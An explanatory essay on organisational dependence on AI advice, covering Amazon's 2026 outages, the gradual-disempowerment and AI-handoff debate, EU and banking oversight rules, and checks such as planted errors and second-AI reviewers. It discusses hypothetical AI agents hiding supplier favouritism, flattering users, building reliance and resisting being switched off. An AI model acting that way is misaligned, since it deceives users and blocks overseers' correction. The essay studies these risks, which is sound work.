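Amazon's website had four serious failures in one week in March 2026, one of which kept shoppers from checking out for about six hours. According to Roytburg, accounts of AI's role in the failures conflict. The Financial Times saw two versions of an internal meeting document. The first listed changes made with generative AI's help as a factor in a series of incidents going back several months, but someone deleted that reference before the meeting. CNBC reported that Dave Treadwell, the executive in charge, had written that safeguards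 for using generative AI were not yet fully established and that he planned to add "controlled friction" to changes in the most critical systems.

Amazon replied that AI-written code caused none of the incidents and that only one involved AI tools. It said an engineer in that incident had followed inaccurate advice that an AI agent had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. It called the meeting routine and denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI.

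Amazon's own version is more instructive here, although the company had an obvious interest in playing down the role of AI. The engineer had formal control and could have rejected the advice. The advice depended on the wiki being up to date, much as a reorder point depends on a delivery time that somebody typed in years ago. An engineer who read the wiki directly might have made the same mistake, but a page often has a date on it or looks neglected, and a summary can leave out those clues.

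If Amazon's account is right, it documents one case of harmful reliance, but there were more if the first version of the internal document was right. Neither can be used to estimate how often Amazon's engineers follow AI advice without checking it, or how often the advice is good, because both cover only problems that led to a meeting.

### Leading the work and being needed for it

It is easier to find figures on how much work AI does than on how much people need it. Roytburg cites early 2026 research by Anthropic which found that AI could in theory handle 94% of tasks in software and mathematics but was automating only about 33%. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's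 own models, and what counts as having "led" the work is partly a matter of judgement, but the growth was very fast if the models applied the same standard in both months.

That figure measures use, not dependence. Suppose two companies each used to complete 100 research projects a year. The first now completes 135, and Claude leads 35 of them. The second still completes 100, but Claude leads 26 of them, and the people who would have led those have left. Claude leads about 26% of the projects at both companies. Without Claude, the first could return to 100 projects if its researchers had kept their skills, while the second would fall to about 74 until it could hire and train replacements.

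The trials by Liu and colleagues came closer to testing dependence than Anthropic's estimate or the study of Claude's conversations, because only the trials took the AI assistant away. People did worse on fractions afterward. The two imaginary companies would look alike in every monthly report on AI use, and the difference would appear only when Claude went offline for long enough to delay a project.

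## The argument from dependent organisations to a lasting loss of human control

If Claude went offline for good, the second of these imaginary companies could recover by hiring researchers from companies like the first. But if every company had let its researchers go, there would be nobody to hire. Some writers on AI risk think dependence could spread through whole societies in this way, and that people could permanently lose control of their future without any AI setting out to take it.

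In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described an early version of this idea. He argued that goals people can measure, such as fewer reported crimes, are easier to pursue than goals they can't, such as less crime, and that machine learning will widen the gap. He expected the pursuit of measurable goals to shape society more over time, and human intentions to shape it less. He called this "going out with a whimper". People would get richer for a while, and there might never be a moment when everyone agreed that something had gone wrong.

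The fullest version comes from Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, who examine the economy, culture and the state. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, give a shorter account of what they call the erosion of control. Their reasoning fits into five premises:

1. Organisations adopt AI advice because it performs better than people's own judgement.
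2. Competition penalises organisations that keep slower human checks.
3. People lose skills they no longer use, along with their knowledge of what the systems assume.
4. Institutions serve people partly because they need people's work and judgement, and that need shrinks.
5. The change becomes too costly to reverse.

The fourth premise comes from Kulveit and colleagues, and the others appear in both works in some form. Neither work discusses forgotten assumptions directly, but both predict that people will stop understanding the systems that decide for them. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that humanity could permanently lose the ability to command resources or influence events, and might even die out, although each step would have looked sensible to whoever took it.

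### From small handovers to large ones

Kokotajlo's *Types of Handoff to AIs* (2026) distinguishes two ways of handing control to AI systems. People hand over decisions when they let the systems decide alone, or when a person stays "in the loop" but in practice accepts whatever the AI recommends. They hand over trust when they put the systems in a position to do them serious harm if the systems chose to. Kokotajlo compares handing over decisions to a child king with a Grand Vizier. The king's word is law, but anyone predicting whether the kingdom will invade its neighbour should study the vizier.

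Similarly, if a buyer accepts every proposal, a forecaster can predict her orders from the program's settings alone. She has handed over the decisions and kept only formal control. The prediction test has a weakness, though, because it gives the same result for a careful buyer who checks every proposal and finds nothing to change. Kokotajlo partly allows for this by treating handover as a matter of degree that depends on how much an AI can get away with.

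The buyer's company relies on the reorder formula's assumptions and on the people who maintain it, but it has not handed over trust in Kokotajlo's sense, because a formula cannot choose to harm anyone. Suppose the company replaces the formula with an AI agent that negotiates with suppliers and writes the reports managers use to judge it. The agent could favour one supplier and hide it, so the company has now handed over trust as well, even though the buyer might still see the same screen and button.

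One reader objected to Kokotajlo that "trust handoff" is a slippery term, because a company's employees could destroy the company if they all decided to, yet few people would say that its shareholders have handed over trust. Another reader suggested adding "epistemic handoff", for a president who makes every decision but bases each one on an AI's briefings. A buyer who changes a tenth of her orders might be in this position if everything she knows about the products comes from the program.

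The five premises are meant to explain how millions of small handovers could together put AI in charge of society, even though a single one, such as handing over soup orders, does not.

### Better advice and slower checks

Companies adopt ordering software because they expect it to do better, which is a weaker claim than the first premise. Ackoff's division installed a system that cost more than ordering by hand, and in one of the two experiments at parts retailers, merchants raised profit by changing the software's forecasts. The premise seems right for large numbers of routine decisions, but companies may have good reason to keep people involved in other decisions. *The Reverse Big Push* (2026) cites a field experiment by Yang and colleagues in which clients relied more on a service, and got more value from it, when a human specialist worked alongside the AI.

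Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, argue that a firm with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers could compete well with one run entirely by AI. They expect AI to be much better at work that someone can judge on its own merits, such as a piece of software, than at strategy over several years. The world is chaotic, so beyond some horizon even a brilliant planner predicts no better than a simple rule of thumb. They also cite test scores from the Swedish army. Men who went on to run companies with at least 250 employees had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, compared with about 1.2 for those who became doctors, but the executives earned three times as much as the doctors.

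Barak and Edelman wrote when GPT-3 was a prominent language model, and AI has since matched professional forecasters. Chaos may limit both equally, but we would also expect a tie if AI were passing human level and still improving. Their human chief executive might also keep the job but have little control. They want an AI adviser to explain how each recommendation would improve a measure such as revenue or market share. The soup shop's manager could have received a convincing explanation of that kind every quarter while the forecast error kept falling.

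The second premise depends on how much checking disadvantages a firm. Kulveit and colleagues think strict human oversight could make a firm uncompetitive. *the last era of human mistakes* similarly predicts that actors who refuse AI advice will lose power to those who take it. Neither estimates the size of the disadvantage. The firm with 1,000 decisions a year would be $10,000 worse off if it checked them all. If its annual sales were $5 million, that would be 0.2% of sales, which would hardly drive it out of business. The disadvantage would be much larger if customers had to wait for the check while a rival answered in a second.

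Competition can also discourage checks that are worth making, such as the $5,000 yearly check of an assumption that all of a firm's recommendations share. Suppose 100 firms skip this check, and each relies on a different assumption that has a 0.4% chance of failing each year. About 96 of the firms would get through ten years without a failure and save $50,000 each, and their managers would look better than those who had paid for checks.

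The first two premises are hard to satisfy together when a system only seems to perform better. In a competitive market, a rival with fuller shelves would take the soup shop's customers, and the bad forecast would not last. In a market with little competition, the forecast could last for years, but a shop that kept slower human checks could also survive. Christiano's scenario is more plausible if competitors all use the same misleading measure, as they might if they bought the same software.

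Firms might not stop even if they could all see the harm coming. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models firms that replace workers who are also their customers. In an invented example, replacing one worker saves a firm $30,000 a year, but the worker then spends less, which costs that firm and nine others $4,000 each in profit. A firm that replaces one worker therefore gains $26,000, but if all ten do so, each saves $30,000 and loses $40,000. A voluntary agreement would not hold, because each firm does better by breaking it. The model is about jobs, however, whereas a firm that skips a check on its orders usually bears most of the loss itself.

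Governments could impose the restraint that firms cannot agree on. Davidson (2025), in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, adds that cooperation is easier because only a few states and companies lead in AI and they deal with each other repeatedly. This is more reassuring about companies than about armies, which have no government above them. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, expect military leaders to replace human operators with faster AI systems. They recall that in September 1983 Soviet satellites reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. The satellites had mistaken sunlight on clouds for missiles. An army without such officers might react faster in every exercise and still be more dangerous. Fujimoto and Benz suggest that each country has reason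 to want its rivals to keep people in control. That gives countries something to negotiate about, though nobody yet has a reliable way to verify such an agreement.

### Skills that people stop practising

The evidence that people do not know what their systems assume is stronger than the evidence that they once knew and forgot. The designer at Ackoff's division may never have understood his own program's real effect. In the fractions trials, people performed worse after losing an AI assistant, but none of the field studies of ordering measured buyers' skill before and after years of automation.

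The supply of skilled people could shrink even if current workers kept all their skills. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) points out that people learn to check work by first doing it, so a firm that automates its junior jobs also stops training the people who would later check the work. A former vendor manager said some categories at Amazon went from twelve people to three. If people stay for ten years on average, a team of twelve trains about six newcomers every five years, and a team of three trains one or two. Kulveit and colleagues think the decline could begin before the software is ready. A firm that expects to automate buying in five years has little reason to train a buyer now.

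The best reply is that people can learn the skills they will need. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* suggests that AI could provide simulated practice. A buyer might deal with more port strikes in a week of simulation than in a career. Amazon's vendor managers, according to Herbrich, now spend more time finding faulty inputs, which may be more useful than choosing quantities by hand. But a simulation depends on its designer's assumptions. If the designer also assumed that delivery always takes four weeks, the buyer would get no practice at noticing that it now takes six.

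### Institutions that need people less

The evidence on stock ordering bears mainly on the first three premises and cannot test the fourth. Amazon came to rely less on the judgement of its purchasing staff, but it still needed its customers' money. Kulveit and colleagues are concerned with a world in which institutions need neither people's judgement nor their money.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments and markets have served people fairly well partly because they need people to function. States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, while companies need workers and customers. In the United States, labour has received about 60% of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Kulveit and colleagues compare states in a future with little human work to states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and can more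 easily ignore them. A government could tax AI companies and share out the money, but citizens would then rely for income on a state that no longer needed their work or taxes. The companies could also use their wealth to influence the state, so people who lost economic power could lose political power too.

Davidson replies that people would still own the capital even if nobody earned wages. AI systems would not own anything by default, and if they did, governments could tax them heavily. He accepts that most people might lose influence, but finds it hard to see how the leaders of the main states and AI companies would lose theirs if their AI did what they wanted. He therefore expects power to end up with a small group of people. He estimates that a future in which all humans lose power even though AI is aligned (reliably does what people intend) is ten times less likely than extreme concentration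 of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. These futures might feel much the same to most people, but rule by a small group would call for different remedies from a process that nobody controls.

Another objection, made in *How to Count AIs* (2026), is that people would keep the vote, and with it the power to regulate AI. Retired people do little paid work, yet many governments look after them, partly because they vote. Norway also makes the comparison with oil states less alarming, since it was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. But the right to vote is a formal kind of control. Kulveit and colleagues worry that politicians will ask AI which laws to pass and how to write them, in which case voters could replace the politicians without changing much.

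### The case for handing over

Some critics accept that AI may take over most decisions but doubt that this would be bad. Davidson points out that people are often selfish and incompetent, and that refusing to hand control to aligned AI "could be a grave mistake". Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, goes further, arguing that AI should make most high-stakes decisions, much as representatives do for voters. Kokotajlo expects those in charge of AI to trust it too early but hand over decisions too late, keeping a person in the loop long after that person has become mainly an obstacle.

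Evidence from ordering supports a modest version of this argument. In the 2020 experiment, the retailer lost money by letting merchants overrule the software's decisions about which products to keep. A company that insisted on human control of every order would lose money through worse decisions.

However, Bentham's Bulldog sets demanding conditions. People should first have strong evidence that the AI has no hidden aims, that it will revise its values for good reasons, and that it has done well at lower-stakes work such as running a company. If competition is as strong as the second premise claims, organisations will hand over decisions before anyone has checked whether these conditions are met. The disagreement is also partly about whether control matters in itself. Someone who cares only about results would not mind losing power, in Oberman's sense, to an adviser that never gives bad advice.

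### Time to respond

Davidson argues that gradual disempowerment would give people a chance to react, which a sudden AI takeover might not. They could study it as it happened and use more capable AI to help them. If everyone were losing control, everyone would also have a strong incentive to stop it. He concludes that much of the work on the problem can wait.

Time helps only if people can see that something is wrong, and the soup shop's accuracy figures hid the problem. Fujimoto and Benz argue that human control of armies may also decline too subtly for people to notice before they have given up their authority. They add that gradual disempowerment is hard to measure because researchers still lack a formal definition of it. One advantage of slow change is that countries and companies will adopt AI at different speeds, so people can compare them. But Christiano expected countries that slowed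 down to fall behind economically and militarily, in which case comparing incomes would favour the countries that had given up the most control.

People could also ask an honest AI to warn them. To make the opposing case as strong as possible, Davidson imagines about twenty leading AI companies whose customers come to prefer systems that flatter them and play down the risks. Users gave high ratings to some disempowering conversations with Claude, which makes such a preference a little more believable. Davidson found the scenario more convincing than he had expected.

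Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that would slow the process, such as public resistance and political conflict. Societies might change course several times. Something similar happened on a small scale at Amazon, where warehouse managers resisted the staffing program and the company increased human involvement elsewhere after its website failures. Kulveit and colleagues consider that people might organise, but expect companies to use their growing wealth to shape policy and public opinion.

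Commentators also disagree about whether people would get a clear opportunity to refuse. Bentham's Bulldog thinks that even a slow handover would include distinct decisions, such as giving AIs control of the legal system. At Amazon, someone did have to decide that buyers must justify their overrides, but a buyer who gradually stops reading the proposals makes no decision that anyone could debate.

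### Dependence and permanence

Hendrycks and colleagues compare society's future reliance on AI to its reliance on power grids, which nobody can switch off without immense disruption. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano described a different obstacle, which is that once people had delegated work to something like 100 billion AI workers, almost everyone doing anything in the world would be an AI that did not want the change undone. A company that switched off an ordinary ordering program would also face disruption, but the program would not resist.

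The cost of returning to ordering by hand can be manageable for one company. If each item takes a minute a week, a chain with 20,000 items would need eight or nine full-time buyers, and it could recruit them as long as other companies still employed people who knew the work. Amazon, with 20 million products, would need more than 8,000. If every retailer had to go back in the same month, there would not be enough experienced buyers. Evidence from single companies can therefore make the change look easier to reverse than it would be for a whole economy.

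Even then, the loss might not be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, an analysis from October 2026, holds that people would have to lose both meaningful influence over civilisation's direction and every realistic means of regaining it. Dependence and temporary delegation are not enough. People can keep that influence without supervising each action, provided they can challenge decisions and change the goals and rules. For example, nobody can switch off the power grid, but governments can still regulate prices and replace one kind of power station with another. The analysis adds that failing to recover by some date would not prove the loss permanent. Anyone who claims permanence has to explain why every route back would stay closed, and no study of ordering systems could supply that explanation.

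AI systems might even return control themselves. *three thoughts on civilisational handoff* (Nardo, 2026) gives four possible reasons. They could conclude that the handover had been a mistake by human standards. They could finish a limited task, such as ending an immediate danger. They could find that they could not make themselves trustworthy with the abilities the next stage required. Or they could have the wrong goals but still be honest enough to say so and step down. All four require the AI to care about human wishes or at least to be honest, so they give little reassurance to someone who doubts that people will choose trustworthy AI. An ordering program could not do any of this, so its users would have to take back control themselves.

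People would have to notice that they had lost control before they could take it back. LessWrong's reference page *Handoff* lists how easily people could reverse a handover separately from who knows about it. A buyer who accepts every proposed order could easily reverse her handover by rejecting the next one with a click. But her manager has no reason to ask her to if he believes she is reading the proposals.

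Nardo concludes that people should not dismantle their decision-making institutions after a handover. A reader replied that this would not be enough, because an institution can continue to exist while its members lose the ability to do its work. Reviewing an AI's proposals does not give people practice in coming up with their own, and their reviews may sound competent long after they have lost that ability. If the AI does well, nothing exposes the loss, and paying people to stay in practice looks like waste. The reader thought people would have to keep practising anyway, but did not say what that practice should involve.

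## Ways to oversee systems that give advice

### Duties to review the output

Many laws on automated decisions require a person to review the output, which helps only if the reviewer can still judge it. The EU's AI Act requires such review for systems it classes as high-risk. *Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Reviewers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must normally confirm each match before anyone acts on it.

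Article 14 also mentions automation bias. Developers must enable reviewers to "remain aware" that they may tend to rely too much on the output, particularly when the system gives information or recommendations. Laux and Ruschemeier believe this is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias (*Automation Bias in the AI Act*, 2025).

The duty does not apply yet. The rules for high-risk systems were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products, according to the leasing industry group Leaseurope. The stand-alone systems include those used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Ordinary stock ordering is not a high-risk use.

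Laux and Ruschemeier object that the duty concerning automation bias falls only on developers. A developer controls the screen and the instructions, but the organisation using the system controls the workload, training and working conditions, which also affect how much people over-rely on it. For example, a developer could put a warning on a buyer's screen but couldn't give her more than 14 seconds per product. They fear that developers will treat the duty as a requirement to display such a warning. Experiments on automation bias suggest that a warning would do little, since Skitka's students knew that their aid could be wrong and often followed it anyway.

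Developers might also make a system express doubt about its own output so that reviewers reject more of it. Reviewers would then reject more good advice too, which would harm the organisation and the people affected. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the law may focus on automation bias because lawmakers prefer some human mistakes to a transfer of decisions to AI. They also expect the duty to be hard to enforce, because one wrong approval does not prove bias and for many decisions nobody knows what the right answer would have been.

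### The SCHUFA ruling

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling, the EU Court of Justice considered who makes a decision in practice. SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman, identified only as OQ, after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her. The company told her the score and outlined its method, but said that the factors and their weights were a trade secret. It also said that its customers, such as lenders, made the actual decisions.

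This mattered because the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that significantly affect a person. If the lender alone had made a decision, the restriction would not have covered SCHUFA.

The court disagreed, holding that producing a score is itself an automated decision when a lender draws strongly on it. A German court had found that a low score leads a bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". Had the ruling gone the other way, OQ might have had nobody to ask for an explanation, since SCHUFA would have had no duty to give one and lenders generally do not know how the score is calculated. Scoring that lenders draw on strongly is therefore unlawful unless a contract requires it, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. The person must also be able to ask for human intervention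 and contest the result.

The lender kept formal control of the loan, but the court looked at de facto control. Its test can't distinguish a lender that studies every low score and agrees with it from one that never looks, because both refuse almost everyone with a low score. The case involved a score that one company passed to another, and the court did not say how much an employee must do before a decision based on the lender's own score stops being "solely" automated. The rule protects people, so it would not apply to decisions about goods, such as an order for soup.

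An EU proposal to simplify data law would have weakened this part of the GDPR. *The Digital Omnibus*, by the digital rights network EDRi, reports that an early compromise draft by the member states did not include that change. The member states agreed their position on the wider reform on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026).

### Green's objection to review duties

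Green thinks that requiring human review can make matters worse. He examined 41 policies on the oversight of government algorithms, 23 of them proposed or enacted laws. He argues that such policies create a false sense of security if people mostly cannot do the reviewing. A government can defend a flawed algorithm by pointing to the person who has the last word, and the agency and its supplier can blame that person when something goes wrong. The GDPR restricts only decisions that are solely automated, so an organisation might add a reviewer who approves everything to avoid the restriction.

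Green proposes what he calls institutional oversight, rather than banning these algorithms or letting them run unsupervised. Before using an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, an agency would have to justify it in writing, with evidence that people can review its output as planned and that it improves their decisions. The agency would publish this justification, and the public would have to review and approve it before the agency could use the algorithm.

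The Allegheny County study is some evidence against Green's view of reviewers. It found that call workers in a child-protection program resisted many of the algorithm's wrong scores, and Green's 41 documents include material on the same program. Merchants at the chain of spare-parts stores also raised profit by changing an algorithm's forecasts. But these cases support Green's demand for evidence, because nobody could have known that the reviewers were doing well without measuring their results.

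Reviewers may also be worth having even if they catch few errors. Green accepts that officials need discretion to respond to a person's circumstances, and someone with an unusual case may need an official who will listen. One drawback of his proposal is that a long approval process before launch would delay good algorithms as well as bad ones, and he acknowledges evidence that algorithms can predict more accurately than public servants. An algorithm's assumptions could also fail five years after approval, so somebody would have to keep checking them.

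### Bank rules on models

American bank regulators have concentrated on the models themselves. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 11-7). It covered models used for purposes such as approving loans and valuing investments. Banks were to document a model's theory, data and limitations, track any assumptions they used to adjust the data, and test the model under conditions outside the ordinary range. A retailer that did this would have a written record that its reorder point assumed four-week delivery, and would know what happened if delivery took six weeks.

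The guidance also called for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's assumptions and get it changed. These people need incentives, competence and influence. According to Ackoff, the managers at his division felt they lacked the competence. The two managers in charge of Nike's installation reportedly protested before the launch, which suggests they had the competence, but they lacked the influence to stop it.

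The regulators did not think a model's users could challenge it enough on their own. Users tend to question results that hurt them and accept those that help them. For example, a loan officer whose bonus depends on the number of loans has little reason to question a model that approves too many. Users may also conclude that a model is safe just because its results look favourable.

In April 2026 the regulators replaced this guidance with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new version keeps effective challenge and still warns that several models can fail together if they share an assumption. But it sets no enforceable standards. Regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can act if a bank manages its models so poorly that unsafe practices result. They expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than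 $30 billion in assets.

The revised guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing fast. It also excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no statistical or economic theory behind them, so a program like the one at Ackoff's division might fall outside it, however costly its faults. Banks remain responsible for controlling whatever the guidance leaves out. In the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the regulators said they planned to ask banks formally about their use of AI. The Financial Express reported in June 2026 that the regulators were already questioning banks but not yet telling them what to do.

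Outsiders can't easily tell how well effective challenge works, because a bank with no losses may have corrected a bad model early or may have been lucky.

### Five checks for a company

A retailer doesn't need a regulator's permission to test its own ordering system. No single test would find all the faults described so far.

| Fault | A check likely to find it | A check likely to miss it |
|---|---|---|
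| Deliveries now take six weeks instead of four | An alarm on delivery times | Planted errors |
| Ackoff's program reorders parts at the maximum | Comparing average stock with a recorded prediction | A list of assumptions that states the intended rule |
| The soup stock has sunk to 60 | Stocking more in randomly chosen stores | Comparing sales with the sales forecast |
| Buyers approve orders without reading them | Planted errors | A list of assumptions |
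| Buyers can no longer order without the program | A period of work without it | Stocking more in randomly chosen stores |

### A register of assumptions

A company can list the assumptions behind its orders, make someone responsible for each one, and set an alarm that goes off when it seems to be wrong. For the item with a reorder point of 499, one assumption is that delivery takes four weeks on average. Suppose delivery times are normally distributed with a standard deviation of one week, and the alarm goes off when the last four deliveries took more than five weeks on average. The chance that the alarm goes off is about 2% if the true average is still four weeks and about 98% if it has risen to six.

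The soup shop could set an alarm to check the assumption that sales equal demand. For example, the alarm could go off whenever the soup sells out in more than half of the weeks in a quarter. At the original stock of 100 cartons, the soup sells out in an average of two weeks in three, so the alarm would probably have gone off before the stock began to fall.

The main drawback is the demand on people's time. A company that tested the delivery times of 3,000 suppliers every quarter would get nearly 70 false alarms each time, and the owners might start to ignore them. Looser limits would produce fewer false alarms but take longer to catch a real change. An owner also needs the authority to change the system. Otherwise, the register will show that someone knew about a problem, but the owner won't be able to fix it.

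A register cannot include assumptions that nobody thought of. Before the problem with white socks, few people at Amazon would have listed the assumption that each colour had only one spelling. The evidence for using a register also comes from examples like these rather than from a trial.

### Predictions on record

Ackoff wanted companies to record the predicted outcome of each decision and later compare it with what happened, even when a manager had used judgement instead of a model. The predictions are easy to store, but somebody has to read the comparisons, which is unlikely if they fill a 600-page report every day.

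A company has to choose carefully what to predict. The soup shop's sales forecast of 60 cartons is right every week, so comparing it with sales would not reveal a problem. The item with a reorder point of 499 is easier to check, because the formula predicts that stock will run out in only 5% of delivery periods. If delivery now takes six weeks, stock will run out in about 92% of them. Two shortages in a row would have a 1 in 400 chance if the formula's assumptions were right, so the buyer would have good reason to investigate after the second.

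A prediction of average stock could have exposed the fault at Ackoff's division. In the earlier hypothetical example, the intended rule would have led to an average of 600 units, but the faulty program kept about 950. This example illustrates how recorded predictions could help, but it doesn't test Ackoff's proposal. A study of four British companies provides somewhat better evidence. Fildes and colleagues had records of both the program's forecasts and the planners' changes to them, so they could tell which kinds of change helped. But such comparisons, like any long record of good results, reveal little about rare failures.

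### Planted errors

A company can test its reviewers by planting faulty proposals among the real ones. In the earlier example, two warehouses had the same override rate of 2%, but staff caught 90% of faulty orders in one and 9% in the other. If the company planted 20 faulty orders in each, staff would probably catch about 18 in the first and two in the second. Estimates from so few orders would be rough (18 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate from about 68% to 99%), but the two warehouses would be easy to tell apart.

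The company must be able to withdraw any planted order that staff approve. Staff also spend time on false problems, and they may start rejecting good proposals because they suspect a test. The company should therefore track how many sound orders they change. In some settings the risks are too high. A child-protection agency, for example, could use invented cases in training, but it could not responsibly send call workers a wrong score for a real family.

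Planted errors measure only whether people catch errors like the planted ones. A buyer who rejects an order for 5,000 umbrellas may still approve one for 60 cartons of soup when customers want 100, because nothing on the screen shows the shortfall. Reviewers may also be more careful during a test than on an ordinary day, although a company could use this to keep them careful by testing constantly.

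In the laboratory experiments on automation bias, the number of planted errors that people caught varied widely. Planting errors can therefore measure attention over an hour or so. But neither those experiments nor the proof by Yin and colleagues about paying people to catch errors can show whether planting errors regularly would keep buyers attentive for years.

### Work without the system

A company can find out whether it depends on a program by asking people to work without it. For example, a buyer for a chain with 20,000 items could choose order quantities for a random 200 before seeing the program's proposals. At one minute per item, this would take three hours and 20 minutes. The company could then compare her choices with the program's and with her own results from the year before. By comparing her first choices with her final ones, it could also measure how much weight she gives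 the program's advice.

The company doesn't need to send her orders to suppliers, so mistakes during the exercise would do no harm. But ordering 200 items on a calm afternoon doesn't show whether a team could place 20,000 orders by Monday after the software failed. To test that, the company would have to actually switch the program off, and some shelves would probably end up empty.

The fractions trials by Liu and colleagues show that taking away an AI assistant can expose dependence, but they don't show that regular practice without it would have prevented the loss of skill. An exercise without the program also won't reveal a faulty assumption in the program if the buyer makes the same assumption. If the program wrongly uses a delivery time of four weeks and she believes that figure is right, she will make the same mistake by hand.

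### A different rule in one store in ten

The soup shop's error persists because the shop never stocks enough to see how much customers want. A chain of 100 such stores could find out by choosing ten at random and raising their stock to 140 cartons a week each. If customers still want 60, 100 or 140 cartons with equal probability, those ten stores would each sell 100 a week on average, while the other 90 would still sell 60. The chain would learn that it had been turning away 40% of demand.

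Suppose a carton costs the store $1 and sells for $2.50, and the store throws away leftovers.

| Weekly stock | Average sales | Average leftovers | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 60 | 0 | $90 |
| 100 | 86.7 | 13.3 | $117 |
| 140 | 100 | 40 | $110 |

A stock of 100 is the best of the three, but the chain needs to try 140 to see all of the demand. At these prices the trial makes money, because each of the ten stores earns $20 a week more than before. If the soup sold for $1.50, each store would earn $20 a week less instead, so a four-week trial would cost $800. The chain would also learn that a stock of 60 was about right, since a store would earn $30 a week with either 60 or 100.

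The chain should choose the stores at random because a manager might pick the ten busiest, where soup would sell well anyway. It should also run the trial for several weeks. If demand rises and falls together across all the stores, perhaps because of the weather, there is a 1 in 3 chance that the first week is weak everywhere, and then every store would sell 60 and the trial would show no difference. The chance of four weak weeks in a row is only 1 in 81.

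The trial's estimate of demand could still be wrong. It could be too low because regular customers who have given up on finding soup may take months to return, or too high if the ten stores attract shoppers from the chain's other stores. The trial also does not fix the forecasting method, so stock would fall again if the chain went back to setting it at average sales.

This check has the best field evidence of the five, because the two experiments on merchants at parts retailers worked in a similar way. The experiments had opposite results, so a company would do better to run its own trial than to assume either result applies to it.

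### AI advisers whose assumptions nobody can list

A person can write down the few assumptions behind a reorder formula. Neither the users nor the developer of a general-purpose AI model could list every assumption behind its advice, because the model learns from vast amounts of text and data. A register can still record which documents the model drew on for its advice, how old they are, which version of the model was used and which tasks somebody has tested it on. If Amazon's account of its website failures is right, an alarm on the age of the wiki page behind the advice might have prevented one of them.

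Users can also look for hidden assumptions by changing one fact at a time. Suppose a buyer gives an AI the figures for the item with a reorder point of 499, then asks again with a delivery time of six weeks. The answer should rise to about 721. If it barely changes, the AI is not using the delivery time properly. She should ask more than once, because a language model can give different answers to the same question. This test finds only the assumptions somebody thinks to vary, and it doesn't show that the AI will look up the right delivery time on its own.

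The AI can also set up an explicit model instead of recommending an order directly. *Supply Chain Management in the AI Era* recommends using language models alongside mathematical models, with documented rules, and describes Microsoft doing this in its cloud supply chain. The language model translates a planner's request into a formal problem, and conventional software solves it. The language model can still leave out an important constraint, such as the size of the warehouse, but a planner who knows which constraints matter can spot the omission more easily in a list than in a persuasive paragraph.

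Recorded predictions and random trials work well for checking an AI's advice on frequent decisions. They work less well when a board asks an AI whether to buy a competitor, because the board can't test the purchase in one region out of ten. The board could ask the AI to predict some early results, such as the competitor's sales over the next two quarters, and wait for those results before signing. A few correct predictions would still be only weak evidence that the AI is right about the purchase as a whole.

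If an adviser benefits when people rely on it, as in Oberman's model, checking its recommendations one at a time may miss the problem, because even harmless advice can build reliance. A company could consider caps and memory resets, but it would also need to measure reliance repeatedly, for instance by planting errors every quarter and checking whether people catch fewer of them.

### A second AI as checker

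A company with too many recommendations for people to review could have a second AI check the first. Its value depends on how often the two make the same mistake. Suppose each is wrong once in 100 decisions, and they give the same wrong answer whenever both are wrong. Let p be the error rate and ρ the correlation between their errors. Then:

chance that both are wrong = p² + ρp(1 − p)

If the errors are independent, ρ is zero and both are wrong once in 10,000 decisions. If ρ is 0.5, both are wrong about once in 200. A company that treated their agreement as independent confirmation would underestimate its remaining errors by a factor of about 50.

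The second AI could still be very useful. With a correlation of 0.5, the two would disagree on about ten decisions in every 1,000, and the first would be wrong in about five of those. If a person checked those ten at $50 each, the company would spend $500 and avoid about five errors that cost $10,000 each. This check would miss about five errors that both AIs made, so the company should also check a small random sample of the cases where they agree.

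A company has to estimate the correlation from data, for example by collecting cases in which the first AI was wrong and counting how many the second would have caught. Planted errors are a weaker test because people may plant mistakes that both systems can easily catch. The company should also be careful with the checker's instructions, since the AI checker in Lijo's experiment missed more errors when he told it to expect fewer.

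Using models from different companies may reduce the errors they share, though research suggests that some will remain. Giving the second AI different information may help more. If both AIs rely on a supplier record that lists a four-week delivery time, both will use that figure. If the second instead reads warehouse arrival dates, it can detect that delivery now takes six weeks, even if both AIs are the same model.
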